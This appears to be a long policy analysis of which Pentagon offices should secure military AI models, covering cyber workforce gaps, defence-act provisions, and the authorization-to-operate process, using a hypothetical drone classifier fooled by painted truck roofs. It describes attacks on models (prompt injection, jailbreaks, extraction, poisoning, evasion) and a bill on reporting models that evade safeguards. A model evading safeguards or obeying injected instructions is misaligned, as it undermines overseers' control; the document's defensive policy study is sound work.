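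All three of GAO's recommendations were still open in its latest published update, from September 2025, though the DoD had partly addressed the one about making its personnel plans consistent. In August 2024, the department had promised to mark the AI roles in its databases by September 2026 and to finish assigning responsibility by the end of March 2027. It had also said it needed more money to do this, and GAO had heard nothing further a year later. Isnor's slides show some progress since then, because the data and AI roles now have a qualification deadline, but they do not show that the services have finished marking who holds those roles.

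For cyber staff, by contrast, the department combines data from ten personnel systems to track vacancies, turnover and hiring times by work role. It should be able to count how many incident responders are missing, but may not be able to do the same for model testers. This gives the cyber institutions a real advantage in record-keeping. AI offices may still have capable testers despite the missing records, and the department could complete those records without moving the work elsewhere.

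### What "AI training" would teach

Both Congress and the DoD now want cyber staff to learn about AI. Section 1515 of the fiscal 2026 defence act requires the DoD, acting through its CIO, to revise its mandatory cybersecurity training by 18 December 2026. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1515* (2025), the training must include the "unique cybersecurity challenges posed by the use of artificial intelligence". It is for troops and civilian employees in general, including those outside cyber jobs.

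The second plan is for specialists. On 17 November 2026 Mark Gorak, a senior official in the CIO's office, announced that every cybersecurity role would have AI as "a fundamental requirement in training" (Vincent (2026), in *Pentagon elevates AI as a ‘fundamental requirement’ for cybersecurity staff training*). He also said that the department would test job candidates on a cyber range, with a time limit that they could meet only by using AI.

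"AI training" can refer to at least three skills, and a person may have one without the others. One is using AI for cyber defence. Suppose a base protects its network with a model that flags suspicious traffic. An analyst with this skill can find an intruder sooner by using an AI assistant to sort through the model's thousands of alerts.

Using AI safely depends on judgement and habit. Analysts should know not to paste secret material into an unapproved chatbot, and should not let an assistant that reads outside email change the firewall unsupervised.

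Someone can be excellent at sorting alerts and careful with chatbots without knowing how to test the model against attack. A tester would alter malicious traffic until the model passed it as normal, and would measure how often this worked for attackers with different amounts of knowledge of the model. If the engineers then added a defence, the tester would design a new attack to get around it.

Section 1515 mainly concerns safe use. Gorak's example of the timed exercise and Cyber Command's plan to add AI to its training both concern using AI to work faster. Breaking Defense describes the plan as a way to ensure that teams can use the new tools. Nothing in these announcements would teach cyber staff to test a model, though the detailed courses might. Wider knowledge of AI should still help, since a network analyst who knows that an attacker can poison a model is more likely to report odd behaviour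 to someone who can investigate it.

### Shortages and retraining

The institutions that might take on this work are already short of people. Gorak said the Department of Defense was 24,000 people short in a cyber workforce of about 240,000. The vacancy rate among its civilian cyber staff was 16.2%, according to department slides from 2025, though it had fallen since fiscal 2023. Sutton told Congress that the department had struggled to recruit people with the right aptitude, to keep experienced operators whom private companies could pay more, and to provide specialised training.

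A workforce of this size can still find people for a small team despite a shortage of 24,000. But the shortage makes commanders reluctant to give up good testers, and the people best able to learn about models are probably among those they least want to lose. AI offices are short of staff too, with vacancies in the CDAO's Responsible AI Division, for example, so staff shortages alone do not favour either side.

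Officials hope that technology will relieve the pressure. Kirsten Davies, the CIO, has said that the department must "throw technology at the cyber problem" and make better use of its skilled people (Graham, 2026, *‘We have to throw technology at the cyber problem,’ Pentagon CIO says*). Sutton expects AI to take over lower-risk tasks so that operators can concentrate on specialised ones. At a hearing that MeriTalk covered, Sutton also defended favouring deeper skills over a larger force. Some of the time saved could go to testing models. But the specialised skills in these plans are mostly for cyber operations, and each AI tool that replaces an analyst's work adds another model that should be tested.

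Participants in the 2022 workshop thought security teams would need retraining before they took on this work. The DoD does not appear to have published an estimate of how long it takes to train a cyber tester to test models, or a machine learning engineer to become a security specialist. Of the 67 core requirements for the AI tester role, only eight cover general networking, cybersecurity, risk management and cloud computing. Most of the rest concern machine learning, statistics, data and the testing of AI. Judging by this list, a machine learning engineer has less to learn for the role than a network tester does.

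The count somewhat understates how much the engineer has to learn, because one line about "cyber threats and vulnerabilities" can stand for years of experience. Someone who must trace an intruder from a stolen password to a poisoned dataset needs much more than the minimum. An engineer may also need a security clearance before seeing the system.

A network tester who already programs could probably learn within months to run published attacks with existing tools. Designing an attack on an unfamiliar defence, or recognising that a reassuring result comes from a weak test, is closer to research and probably takes years to learn. A one-semester university course in machine learning can easily take more than 100 hours, so a tester who did only the minimum 20 hours of further training a year would need over five years to finish one.

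A cyber office that wants capable model testers within a year would have to recruit people who already know machine learning. It would compete for them with private companies and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO).

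## Legal authorities

A cyber office could employ the right testers and still lack the authority to make a drone programme retrain its model. Those who favour giving cyber institutions this role assume that these institutions already have such powers and that AI offices do not. Most of the relevant law is recent and comes from the annual defence authorisation acts, which Congress uses to set policy for the armed forces as well as to approve their programmes.

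### Section 1512 and its list of threats

The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026 became law on 18 December 2025. Section 1512, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), gave the Secretary of Defense 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to put in place a department-wide policy for the "cybersecurity and associated governance" of AI. The policy must cover security measures throughout a system's life, recognised industry frameworks, and standards for testing, auditing and monitoring. It must also set training requirements so that staff can find and reduce weaknesses specific to AI, and address seven threats named in the section.

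| Threat named in section 1512 | What the attacker does | What the attacker needs to reach |
|---|---|---|
| Model serialization attack | Hides code in a saved model file, which runs when someone loads the file | The file, or the site that supplies it |
| Model tampering | Changes a finished model, for example by altering its parameters | The place where the model is stored |
| Data leakage | Gets confidential data out of a model or the system around it | The model's answers, or its storage |
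| Adversarial prompt injection | Hides instructions in material that a language model reads | Any text the model will read |
| Model extraction | Builds a copy from the model's answers | Permission to submit inputs |
| Model jailbreak | Words a request so that the model ignores its restrictions | An ordinary user's account |
| Supply chain attack | Corrupts software, data or parts before delivery | A supplier |

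Of the threats listed in section 1512, serialization attacks, tampering, leakage and supply chain attacks closely resemble ones that network defenders already deal with. Prompt injection and jailbreaks mainly affect language models. The list omits evasion, which is an odd gap in a law for armed forces that use models to sort imagery. It also omits data poisoning, although tampering and supply chain attacks could cover much of it. The Congressional Research Service's summary of section 1512 includes poisoning and an instruction to extend existing cybersecurity frameworks, but both are in section 1513 of the statute.

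The department may add to the list, because Congress introduced it with "including". The testing standards must also protect systems against "corruption and unauthorized manipulation", a phrase that could be read broadly to cover evasion. But Congress prescribed no test, performance level or schedule for repeating tests. Officials could meet the requirement by scanning model files for hidden code and trying known jailbreaks on a chatbot, without testing a target-recognition model on altered photographs.

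Congress seems to have come to see the subject as cybersecurity. In an earlier draft, the House Armed Services Committee put a provision with the same title under "Artificial Intelligence", while the final act puts it under "Cybersecurity". The new heading gives some support to ownership by cyber institutions, but Congress assigned the duty to the Secretary, who can delegate it to any office.

Elsewhere in the act, Congress named specific offices. Section 1515, on cybersecurity training, names the CIO. Under section 1533, the CDAO leads the team that will write a framework for assessing AI models, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). Congress therefore knew how to assign work to a particular office, but did not do so for AI security.

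It is unclear whether the department met its deadlines. Besides the policy, it had to give the armed services committees a report by 31 August 2026 on how well its existing practices worked. The report was to cover gaps in security, the risks of authorised and unauthorised AI software, including foreign models, and commercial tools that might help. Three weeks before the deadline, the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* described the report as still due. Neither the policy nor the report seems to have become public since then, and the department does not appear to have announced which office led the work.

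Despite that silence, the department may have met the deadlines, since Congress did not require publication and the policy may exist in a restricted form. At the end of June, Basumallik and colleagues also found no public sign that the department had set up a steering committee on advanced AI, which the same act required by 1 April. Still, anyone who argues that a cyber office already has charge of AI security should be able to cite a policy that names that office, and so far nobody outside the department can.

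### Contractors and the NSA

Section 1513 provides the best legal support for the argument for cyber institutions. It covers companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department. Under the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), the Secretary must write a security framework and require contractors to follow it, by changing the department's purchasing regulations or taking similar action. As far as feasible, the framework must extend existing ones such as the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, under which contractors show that they protect sensitive defence information. Congress also wanted the extra protections for highly capable AI to suit all the department's software where possible, though it allowed for components designed only for AI.

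The framework must address data poisoning and "adversarial tampering". The technology it protects includes a model's parameters, its training data and the software that evaluates whether the model is trustworthy. Including the evaluation software makes sense, because an intruder who altered it could make a weak model pass its tests. But a contractor could perfectly secure all of these on its computers and still deliver a detector that fails when someone sticks tape on a vehicle.

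Congress asked for a progress update by 16 June 2026 but set no date for finishing the framework. The department was to build on its existing cyber certification programme. On 13 July, however, the Pentagon suspended the programme's second phase, which was to start on 10 November, and began a review meant to reduce the burden on companies, the Washington Examiner reported. The programme gives the department less of a head start while it is under review.

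The law also requires the Secretary to weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI down against the benefits of better security. Basumallik and colleagues expect speed to win, and they point to a January 2026 strategy memo in which the Secretary, Pete Hegseth, used almost those words. On 5 June, eleven days before the security policy was due, a presidential memorandum gave the department 120 days to revise its purchasing so that it could bring in the most advanced models rapidly.

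Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, was more hopeful about security. Kraus thought the department might water down the broader assessment of AI models, but noted that cybersecurity was one safety-related subject on which the Pentagon and Congress appeared to agree. Hegseth's definition of responsible AI includes the words "employed securely". If Kraus is right, the label matters, because an official who asks for a delay to close a security hole may be heard when one who wants time to study reliability would not. That advantage for cyber institutions is political, though, and the July suspension suggests that security requirements can also look like red tape.

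The NSA has a clearer mandate than most. Kraus notes that Congress wrote the agency's AI Security Center into law in the fiscal 2025 act, which should make it harder for a future director to close. Section 6601 of the fiscal 2026 act requires the agency to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by foreign states. The Congressional Research Service adds that this work includes identifying vulnerabilities in the AI supply chain.

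A programme manager can ignore guidance, even when it is very useful. Theft and sabotage are also things an opponent does to a model or its components. Corrupting the training data would count as sabotage, but repainting a truck to confuse the finished model probably would not.

The NSA wants a larger role. In August 2026 a senior official said the agency would like access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, 2026). The agency plays a key part in the government's new voluntary programme for testing models, though its deputy director would not say which companies had joined.

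Access would help a tester a great deal if it included the model's parameters, because the tester could then calculate which small change to an input would do the most harm instead of guessing from the model's answers. Companies might show more to an agency with cleared staff and secure buildings than to a small AI office. But they take part voluntarily and can stop, so the programme gives the NSA no legal power to require access.

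### Proposals for fiscal 2027

In May 2026 a House subcommittee proposed two further changes, both under the heading "Cybersecurity". The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* contains their wording. Section numbers restart each year, so these sections are unrelated to those with the same numbers in the earlier act.

Section 1501 would create one department-wide programme for reporting, tracking and fixing AI incidents and vulnerabilities. The Secretary would choose an official to receive the reports and sort them by whether they needed a response from the whole department, one programme or a local unit. The most serious group would require a written plan of correction, and the official would have to see proof that any fixes in the plan were in place before the system continued in operational use. Soldiers, civilian employees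 and contractors could report problems in good faith without punishment, and the programme would need a way to obtain logs and information about the model.

The definitions are the best part. An incident would be an event in which an AI system causes unintended harm, operates outside its approved limits, "materially degrades mission performance", or could foreseeably have done significant harm. A vulnerability would include an exploitable weakness that could affect a mission or produce unintended behaviour. Neither definition depends on how an attacker got in or whether there was an attacker.

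A unit whose detector missed repainted vehicles would therefore not have to decide whether the cause was an attack or ordinary camouflage before filing a report. If several units reported similar misses, the official could notice the pattern and order a test. The drafters based their approach on programmes for reporting safety incidents and disclosing software flaws, which may be why the definitions suit models so well. They did not require the official to come from a cyber office.

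Under Section 1502, the Secretary would instead review who is responsible for cybersecurity, information technology and network defence, and would name a single official accountable for the security of the department's "information networks". The review would cover the CIO, the Assistant Secretary for Cyber Policy, the Principal Cyber Advisor, Cyber Command, the Cyber Defense Command and any other office the Secretary added. The Secretary could merge or move their functions within a year, but could create a new office for this purpose only after finding that it was necessary.

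This restriction applies only to reorganisations under section 1502, so it would not prevent the department from setting up an AI red team for other reasons. It is too narrow to show that Congress is reluctant to create new offices, though a supporter of cyber institutions could read it that way. The bill also protects the functions needed to run and defend networks during the reorganisation, but gives no similar protection to the testing of models. A small team of model testers inside one of these offices might therefore seem expendable.

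The proposal also weakens the claim that cyber institutions offer a clear line of command. The subcommittee wanted to reduce overlap and fragmentation among five existing offices or officials and make one person accountable for the networks they already defend. Until the department does so, giving "the cyber institutions" responsibility for models would not settle which of them had it. The same bill would have the CDAO write a framework for bringing in, securing and authorising AI on the department's shared platforms, so even the House was not assigning all AI security work to one part of the department.

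Neither section appears to have become law. The House passed its version of the act on 22 July 2026 by 216 votes to 212. The week before, Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate version over the war in Iran, and House Republicans had tied their bill to a disputed voting law (Lee, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, 2026). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House's text with the Senate committee's. *Defense, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of that year's spending bill, also cites the act by its Senate bill number.

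Incident reporting has a fair chance of surviving negotiations because, according to Basumallik and colleagues, it appears in the committee drafts of both chambers. The final wording may differ from the May text, and a change to the definitions would matter more than a change to the programme's name. If negotiators replaced "mission performance" with a phrase about unauthorised access, most cases of evasion would fall outside the definition.

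Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand have meanwhile tried to get information from the companies that make the models. Their Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act would apply to AI contractors that have deals worth $100 million or more and meet some further conditions, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026). The Secretary would have 180 days to write the regulations.

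A company would have to tell the department who could access its model's parameters and training, and report any theft or sabotage. It would also have to disclose any occasion when the model evaded safeguards or took unprompted actions. Every 90 days it would certify that its information was still accurate. It would have to report serious incidents, such as the theft of a model's parameters, within 72 hours of discovering them, and vulnerabilities and worrying behaviour within seven days of discovering that the problem was material.

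The seven-day rule still gives a company some room to delay, because it can take its time over that judgement. Even so, the bill would give the department information that it now gets mostly by asking. The bill seems to be written for firms the size of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, which are among the eight companies that agreed in May 2026 to put their models on classified networks. It might well not cover a small company whose detector is used on a drone. Like section 1512, it lets the Secretary choose which office does the work. In October it was only a proposal.

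### An attack that needs no access

Suppose an opponent paints a pattern on the roofs of its trucks, and the detector on a surveillance drone classifies the trucks as sheds. The opponent has not logged in to anything or sent the drone a message. The drone's computers are working as designed, and the network carries the misclassification to headquarters without a fault.

The Cyber Defense Command has authority over networks, but here it has no intruder to remove and no hostile connection to block. It could order the drone off the network, which would stop the mistakes but also deprive the army of the drone's pictures. Warning the analysts, adding a second kind of sensor or retraining the detector would be more useful, but the authority to order those steps would normally belong to the commander who flies the drone and the programme that bought it.

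The difficulty comes from the federal statute that defines information security as protecting information and systems from unauthorised access, use, disclosure, disruption, modification or destruction. The painted roofs arguably disrupt the detector, but the disruption must also be unauthorised. That requirement makes little sense here, because camouflage is a lawful ruse of war and an army does not need its enemy's permission to paint its own trucks.

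The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American anti-hacking statute, offers a rough parallel. Liability depends largely on whether someone used a computer without authorisation or went beyond the access they had. A person who holds a doctored road sign in front of a self-driving car has done neither in any ordinary sense. The statute also punishes people who damage a computer by sending it code or commands, and a prosecutor might try to apply that provision to the sign. The statute does not limit what a military office may do about its own drones, but it shows how closely the law ties hacking to unauthorised access.

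A cyber office can do more about other model-level attacks. If an intruder breaks into a military database and alters training examples, existing authority fully covers the case. Someone can plant a prompt injection on their own web page without breaking into anything, but an AI agent that obeys it acts through accounts and connections that defenders can monitor and restrict. Extraction is harder to deal with because the attacker may be a permitted user asking permitted questions, but defenders can still limit how many questions each account asks.

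Existing cyber authority is most useful for language models connected to networks, which the department is now installing on its classified systems. It is least useful for models that interpret sensor data from the physical world, where the opponent controls much of what the sensors record. An army could reasonably worry more about attacks on these models, because a truck they miss may be carrying a missile.

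### Rewriting the authority

Supporters of cyber institutions can reply that legal authority is only wording, which Congress or the Secretary can change. Congress has already begun to do so by using the word "cybersecurity" in section 1512 for a policy that covers jailbreaks, which need not involve a break-in. The House's section 1501 would go further and define incidents by their effect on the mission. Inside the department, leaders can move whole offices, as the Deputy Secretary did with the CDAO in 2025.

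The reply is correct, but it weakens the original argument. If new wording can give Cyber Command power over a drone's detector, it can give the same power to the CDAO or the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. Existing authority is then no longer much of a reason to prefer the cyber office. The office keeps a smaller advantage, because officials usually find it easier to extend a policy that every programme already follows than to get programmes to follow an unfamiliar one.

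Congress seemed unsure whether the department had the powers it needed. It required the August 2026 report to include a list of any further authorities, resources or laws needed to carry out the AI security policy. If the department did submit that list, it would be the best available evidence on this part of premise 2.

Cyber Command may be harder to change than the other candidates. In section 1508 of the fiscal 2026 act, Congress restricted the use of funds to modify the authorities of the command's chief, according to the Congressional Research Service. The drafters were probably not thinking about machine learning, but a plan to make the chief responsible for model security would have to overcome the restriction or wait for it to lapse. The CIO's power to set policy looks easier to expand, and Congress already called for a policy in section 1512.

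New wording could also be too broad. The definitions in the House bill suit a reporting programme because they cover almost any failure that matters. They would be far too broad for setting a cyber command's responsibilities, since they would include a detector that fails in fog. Armed forces have dealt with dummy tanks and radar decoys for generations, mostly through their intelligence staff and the units that operate the sensors. There seems little reason to transfer that job to Cyber Command because an inflatable tank has fooled a model rather than a human analyst.

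A more modest rule would apply to the system, whatever the method of attack. Before the drone flew, its programme would have to show how often the detector failed on altered images, and an official would decide whether that failure rate was acceptable. The rule would not have to define what counts as access, and it could build on the security authorisation that the department's systems already need before they operate.

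## Approval to operate as a point of control

A drone programme needs an authorization to operate before it can go into service, though it can ignore the NSA's guidance and put off testing its model for years. DoD's (2022) instruction on the Risk Management Framework applies this rule to every system with digital capabilities, including weapons and stand-alone equipment. A requirement attached to the authorization would therefore apply even to programme managers who don't know about evasion attacks or don't want to pay to test for them.

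Control over approval is probably the strongest argument for giving cyber institutions ownership of this defence. *Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes the authorization as the approving official's "sole leverage" to enforce cybersecurity. Users often see a system's security features as a hindrance, and vendors resist costly changes to a product they already sell.

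However, cyber institutions have less control over approval than the argument requires. The heads of the armed services and defence agencies appoint the authorizing officials. The Department of the Air Force alone has had more than two dozen, each responsible for a field such as aircraft, finance or space operations. Cyber Command supports these officials by telling them about threats and how much risk its own forces can tolerate. The CIO's office writes the rules that all the officials follow, so it is the cyber institution best placed to use approval to protect models. It could do this by changing what an official must see before signing.

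### The seven steps

The Risk Management Framework has seven steps, which DoD took from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the civilian agency that sets US technical standards.

| Step | Mainly responsible | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Senior officials and the system's owner | Assign roles, decide how much risk to tolerate, and settle what counts as part of the system |
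| Categorize | System owner | Rate the harm from a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability |
| Select | System owner | Choose and adjust security controls, then get the authorizing official to approve the plan |
| Implement | System owner | Put the controls in place and record how they work |
| Assess | An assessor whom the authorizing official selects | Check that the controls do what they should, and report weaknesses |
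| Authorize | Authorizing official | Authorise the system, authorise it with conditions, or refuse |
| Monitor | All three | Track changes, repeat assessments, and revise the decision if the risk changes |

A control is a safeguard, such as encryption or a rule about who may alter a file. NIST's catalogue has over 1,000 controls, and according to Carroll most military systems must meet several hundred. If the assessor finds weaknesses that the owner cannot fix at once, they go into a plan of action and milestones, which lists a remedy for each.

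The department treats AI models as components of a system, and components do not need their own authorization. They go through a shorter procedure called "Assess Only", and the results are added to the file of the system they belong to.

### The Tailoring Guide

DoD (2025) adapted the framework to AI in its *AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide*, whose second version appeared in July 2025. In 2024, David McKeown, then the department's chief information security officer, told Federal News Network about a set of controls for AI that his team had developed. He called it "a little bit more vague" than the usual instructions, but a start.

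The guide contains advice and best practices, and it is "up to stakeholders" to decide which of the listed measures are appropriate and feasible. The system as a whole must still pass through the framework, but most of the AI-specific material is optional. The guide does not apply retroactively to systems already in operation, although the department wants organisations to use it when they upgrade those systems and in their annual reviews.

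DoD divides an AI system into the model and the infrastructure layer, meaning the computers, storage and network that host it. The infrastructure needs an authorization to operate, but the model needs only the shorter assessment. Evidence about the model, which should include its origin, training and test results, goes into the infrastructure's file for the authorizing official to review.

The guide lists threats for each stage of a system's life, drawn from ATLAS, MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI. It places poisoning in the development stage, with remedies that suit the threat fairly well. It advises developers to choose trustworthy data sources, restrict who can change the data, and watch training for unexpected alterations.

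Evasion is one of 23 threats listed under deployment, which also include extraction, denial of service and theft of intellectual property. A single paragraph recommends remedies for all 23, such as configuration control, encryption, scanning and monitoring. About 120 controls follow, but they are not matched to specific threats. Someone worried about evasion would have to pick out the relevant ones, probably input validation and system monitoring. Many of the others, such as limits on failed logins, would do nothing against an evasion attack such as a pattern painted on a truck's roof.

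The guide covers adversarial testing but is far from specific. During development, it lists threat modelling, vulnerability analysis, and penetration testing of models as well as infrastructure. It also calls for testing in realistic, contested conditions to confirm that protections against supply chain threats work. But its list for deployed systems omits penetration testing, and the guide does not explain what a penetration test of a model should involve. It also sets no failure rate above which a model should not be used. DoD concedes that there is "no one-size-fits-all answer" to what evidence is sufficient.

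The most serious gap arises because the department separates security from performance. The guide leaves expectations about AI performance to the CDAO's Responsible AI Toolkit, and anticipates that the CDAO and system owners will set the thresholds for monitoring a model. Authorizing officials "are not responsible for model performance", although they should consider performance figures when making decisions.

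Separating performance from security does not work for evasion, because a classifier's robust accuracy measures both. Under the same guide, one authorizing official could refuse to approve a model that fails too often under attack, while another could leave the matter to the AI staff, who do not sign the authorization.

### MITRE's SAFE-AI

In *SAFE-AI*, Kressel, Perrella and colleagues (2025) at MITRE took the same approach further. They selected 100 controls for federal AI systems from NIST's catalogue, divided each system into its environment, software platform, models and data, and matched threats to controls for each part. They also described the risk likely to remain once the controls are in place, which the DoD guide does not do for each threat. They warned that assessors used to ordinary computer systems might overlook threats specific to AI, and recommended that organisations bring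 in AI experts at the first step.

For evasion, Kressel and colleagues list three controls: watching accounts for unusual use, detecting forbidden information as it moves between security domains, and validating inputs. All three apply to the software platform rather than the model. They begin the entry on remaining risk by conceding that carefully crafted malicious input "is difficult to prevent". An authorizing official who read that sentence would at least know that a model could have every listed control in place and still not be safe from evasion.

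Physical attacks on what a sensor sees, such as a printed patch that deceives a classifier, appear under "Physical breaches", where the only control is tamper resistance and detection. Kressel and colleagues reason that sensors in the field are hard to guard whether or not a system uses AI, so the remaining risk is the same in both cases. That is true when an intruder tampers with a drone, but much less convincing when a truck is painted to deceive the drone's classifier, because nobody has touched the drone and a human analyst looking at the picture might still see a truck.

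The DoD guide does include a direct question about robustness. Its sample interview questions for the "Malicious Code Protection" control have assessors ask how the programme evaluates its model against adversarial attacks. The expected answer is that the programme evaluates it regularly, followed by a blank for the methods. A vendor could fill in the name of a testing tool and satisfy the assessor without revealing the result. The guide is still stronger on this point than Kressel and colleagues, who list penetration testing for the environment and platform but not for models.

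### A drone classifier's path to approval

Approval can depend heavily on the people involved. Suppose the Army wants a small surveillance drone with an onboard classifier that labels vehicles and buildings. The vendor reports that the classifier labels 94% of ordinary photographs correctly. Its accuracy falls to 55% if an opponent paints certain patterns on vehicle roofs, but nobody has measured this.

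The system's owner first categorises the drone, rating integrity as high because wrong labels could mislead a commander. This rating brings in stricter controls against unauthorised changes to data. The controls protect the picture on its way from the camera to headquarters, but they do not address an opponent who paints a vehicle's roof to cause a wrong label, because the picture itself is unaltered. The file would cover evasion at this stage only if someone wrote in the risk assessment that opponents were likely to change how their vehicles looked.

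When selecting controls, the owner keeps input validation and monitoring. Here, input validation only checks that each image comes from the drone's camera in the right format, so an image of the painted truck passes. The owner leaves out penetration testing of the model because the vendor will not hand over its parameters, and notes the reason in the security plan. The authorizing official approves the plan.

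The weakness is probably most likely to go unnoticed when an official reviews the plan. An alert official could notice that the plan includes no test that attacks the model, and send it back. After that, the assessor will compare the drone with the plan, so a test that the plan omits will not count as missing.

Carroll follows an imagined drone programme through the same process, with an assessor who has one to two weeks and no familiarity with AI. Such an assessor could assess the Army's drone conscientiously and still miss the problem. The assessor confirms that the model file is the one the vendor shipped, scans the software libraries for known flaws, and asks about robustness. The vendor's engineer replies that the company evaluates the model regularly. The scan cannot find the weakness because no vulnerability database has an entry for evasion of this classifier.

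The list of unresolved weaknesses then contains an outdated library and an incomplete log. The authorizing official sees a tidy file that includes the 94% figure and signs. Carroll notes that officials with long queues tend to treat complete, familiar paperwork as a sign that a programme is rigorous.

The outcome would have been different if a tester had attacked the model before the assessment. DoD requires programmes to send their cybersecurity test results to the authorizing official, so the 55% would have gone into the file if the Army counted the test as a cybersecurity test. The assessor could then have reported it as a weakness, and the owner would have had to list it.

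Even then, the weakness doesn't fit the list well, because the department expects programmes to close the entries. If the Army retrained the classifier on patterned roofs and raised the figure to 75%, an opponent could then look for new patterns. Either the entry would stay open for as long as the drone flew, or somebody would close it because the retraining was finished, even though the weakness remained.

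It would be more accurate to record the remaining risk as accepted and limit how the Army uses the drone. The framework already lets the official attach conditions to the authorization, such as requiring analysts to check any "shed" that was not there the day before and forbidding anyone to choose a target from the labels alone. The official would need a numerical estimate of that risk, though, and someone in a cyber office or an AI office would have to supply it.

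### Delay and paperwork

Critics usually complain that the approval process is slow and relies on documents. The government keeps no consistent figures on how long approval takes. Carroll cites a cybersecurity firm's survey of 20 of its own projects, in which approval took up to 36 months and more than half the projects lost time getting access to the right computer portals. One authorizing official may be responsible for hundreds of systems with only a few staff. Carroll also quotes a former intelligence officer who believed that civilians had died because fixes for known software problems were waiting for approval.

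If that is right, a new test for models could do harm as well as good. A commander might reasonably prefer a classifier that an enemy can sometimes fool to no classifier at all.

The quality of the reviews is a bigger problem for this argument than their speed. Carroll found that assessments range from a telephone call to a physical audit. Assessors routinely ask cloud-based programmes for irrelevant hardware documents. The department's instruction requires authorizing officials to have expertise in the technology they approve, but Carroll found that they often lack deep familiarity with it, and expects AI to widen the gap. The process can become "compliance theater", in which people complete the checklist without understanding the risk.

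Programmes also go "authorizing official shopping", looking for any official with time to take them on and sometimes for one who requires less. If only some officials required models to be tested against attacks, a vendor with a fragile classifier would have a good reason to avoid those officials.

These criticisms apply more to adding another checklist than to adding a test. A programme can describe a control well and still operate it badly, but it cannot so easily use documentation to get a good score on images it has never seen. The test must be demanding, because a vulnerable model can score well against a weak attack. It would not necessarily add much delay. Drawing on practitioners' accounts, Carroll judges that newcomers lose a disproportionate share of their time early on, in finding an official and learning what that official wants. The programme could run attacks on its model during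 those months.

Carroll recommends that officials publish the "critical controls" they care about most. If evidence of robustness were one of them, the Army could put the test into its contract and the vendor could include the cost in its bid. Contracts are often too vague for this now. Carroll cites a 2021 GAO review in which three of five weapon programmes had left specific cybersecurity requirements out of their contracts at award. Contractors told GAO that they could not tell from phrases such as "comply with the RMF" what the government wanted.

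Authorizing officials may still have little reason to care about evasion. The federal law behind the process emphasises preventing breaches, and officials answer for those. If the drone misses a truck, investigators will probably start with the vendor or the unit that flew it. An official who has a long queue and can choose which controls to require is unlikely to ask for the test unprompted. The CIO would have to require it, at least for models whose mistakes could kill people.

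Carroll's remedy in *Outpaced* is "AI red teams", which here means AI agents that continuously attack a system to find its weaknesses, rather than people who attack AI. Such agents might be good at finding patterns that fool a classifier, but someone would have to give them that task.

### A model that changes after approval

An authorization covers a system as it was on a particular day. Suppose that six months later the Army's engineers retrain the classifier on winter photographs. It then gets 96% of ordinary pictures right, but its accuracy on painted roofs drops from 75% to 50%. The engineers record the change as an improvement, and the official who accepted a 25% failure rate on painted roofs has in effect accepted a rate of 50% without knowing it.

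Existing rules would not reliably catch this. According to the guide, adding a model to an approved system "will typically not require a new system authorization", although the authorizing official has the final say and a change in risk should lead to a new decision. Significant changes are supposed to restart the process, but Carroll found that the department does not define "significant" precisely. A programme manager can install an update and hope nobody objects, or hold it back for months while troops use the older version.

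The guide usefully recommends deciding before deployment what would make retraining necessary. The programme could settle the tests for the retrained model at the same time. The authorization would then state that any new version must score at least 70% on a set of attacks before it reaches a drone, and that the decision returns to the official if it scores lower.

Some military software units already have approval for their process of building and checking software, rather than for each finished version. Kessel Run, an Air Force unit, obtained this kind of continuous authorization in 2018. Its developers could then release updates that passed the checks without returning to the authorizing official each time. If a classifier were approved this way, the checks would include an adversarial attack on the model.

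The set of attacks would also have to change. If engineers can see the test images, they will eventually train the model to pass the test, perhaps unintentionally. Someone outside the programme would need to add new attacks, and an automated check cannot do that unless someone builds it to search for them.

### The replacement of the framework

The department is now replacing the Risk Management Framework (RMF), so approval to operate (ATO) may not remain a point of control. In September 2025 the Department of War announced a Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct and said the old framework had relied too much on "static checklists and manual processes". The construct has five phases, from design to operations, and depends heavily on automation and continuous monitoring. Earlier that year Katie Arrington, who was performing the CIO's duties, spoke of "blowing up the RMF, blowing up the ATOs".

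Kirsten Davies, the current CIO, has continued the work in calmer language. According to GovCIO Media's *Pentagon CIO Says RMF, ATO Reforms Underway*, Davies told a 2026 conference in Baltimore that the department was overhauling both the framework and the authorization process. Davies wanted to replace periodic reviews with real-time information about threats and weaknesses, and to make reciprocity, in which one official accepts another's assessment, a foundation of the new process.

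Approval seems likely to survive, despite the talk of demolition. One of the construct's ten principles is a "constant ATO posture", so the authorization remains but is supposed to stay current. The construct's test phase also includes stress testing before a system reaches full operating capability. Congress is regulating authorizations rather than abolishing them. Carroll notes that section 1521 of the fiscal 2026 defence act requires timelines, appeals against delay and written reasons when an approval is late, and that the department must report its decisions and denials to Congress twice a year.

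The timelines could make robustness testing harder to defend. An official who wants three more weeks to attack a classifier will have to justify the delay in writing, whereas skipping the test needs no justification because it is optional. If the test were compulsory, the official could easily justify the delay by citing the requirement.

Continuous monitoring clearly helps with ordinary software, because a computer can check automatically which version is running and whether it has known flaws. It helps less with the painted truck, because the drone can label the truck a shed while its software is up to date and the monitoring shows no fault. To notice the error, somebody must compare a sample of the labels with what was on the ground, using human analysts or another sensor. Monitoring might catch a sudden change, such as a day when the drone detects no trucks, but an opponent who paints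 only the most important vehicles would be hard to detect this way.

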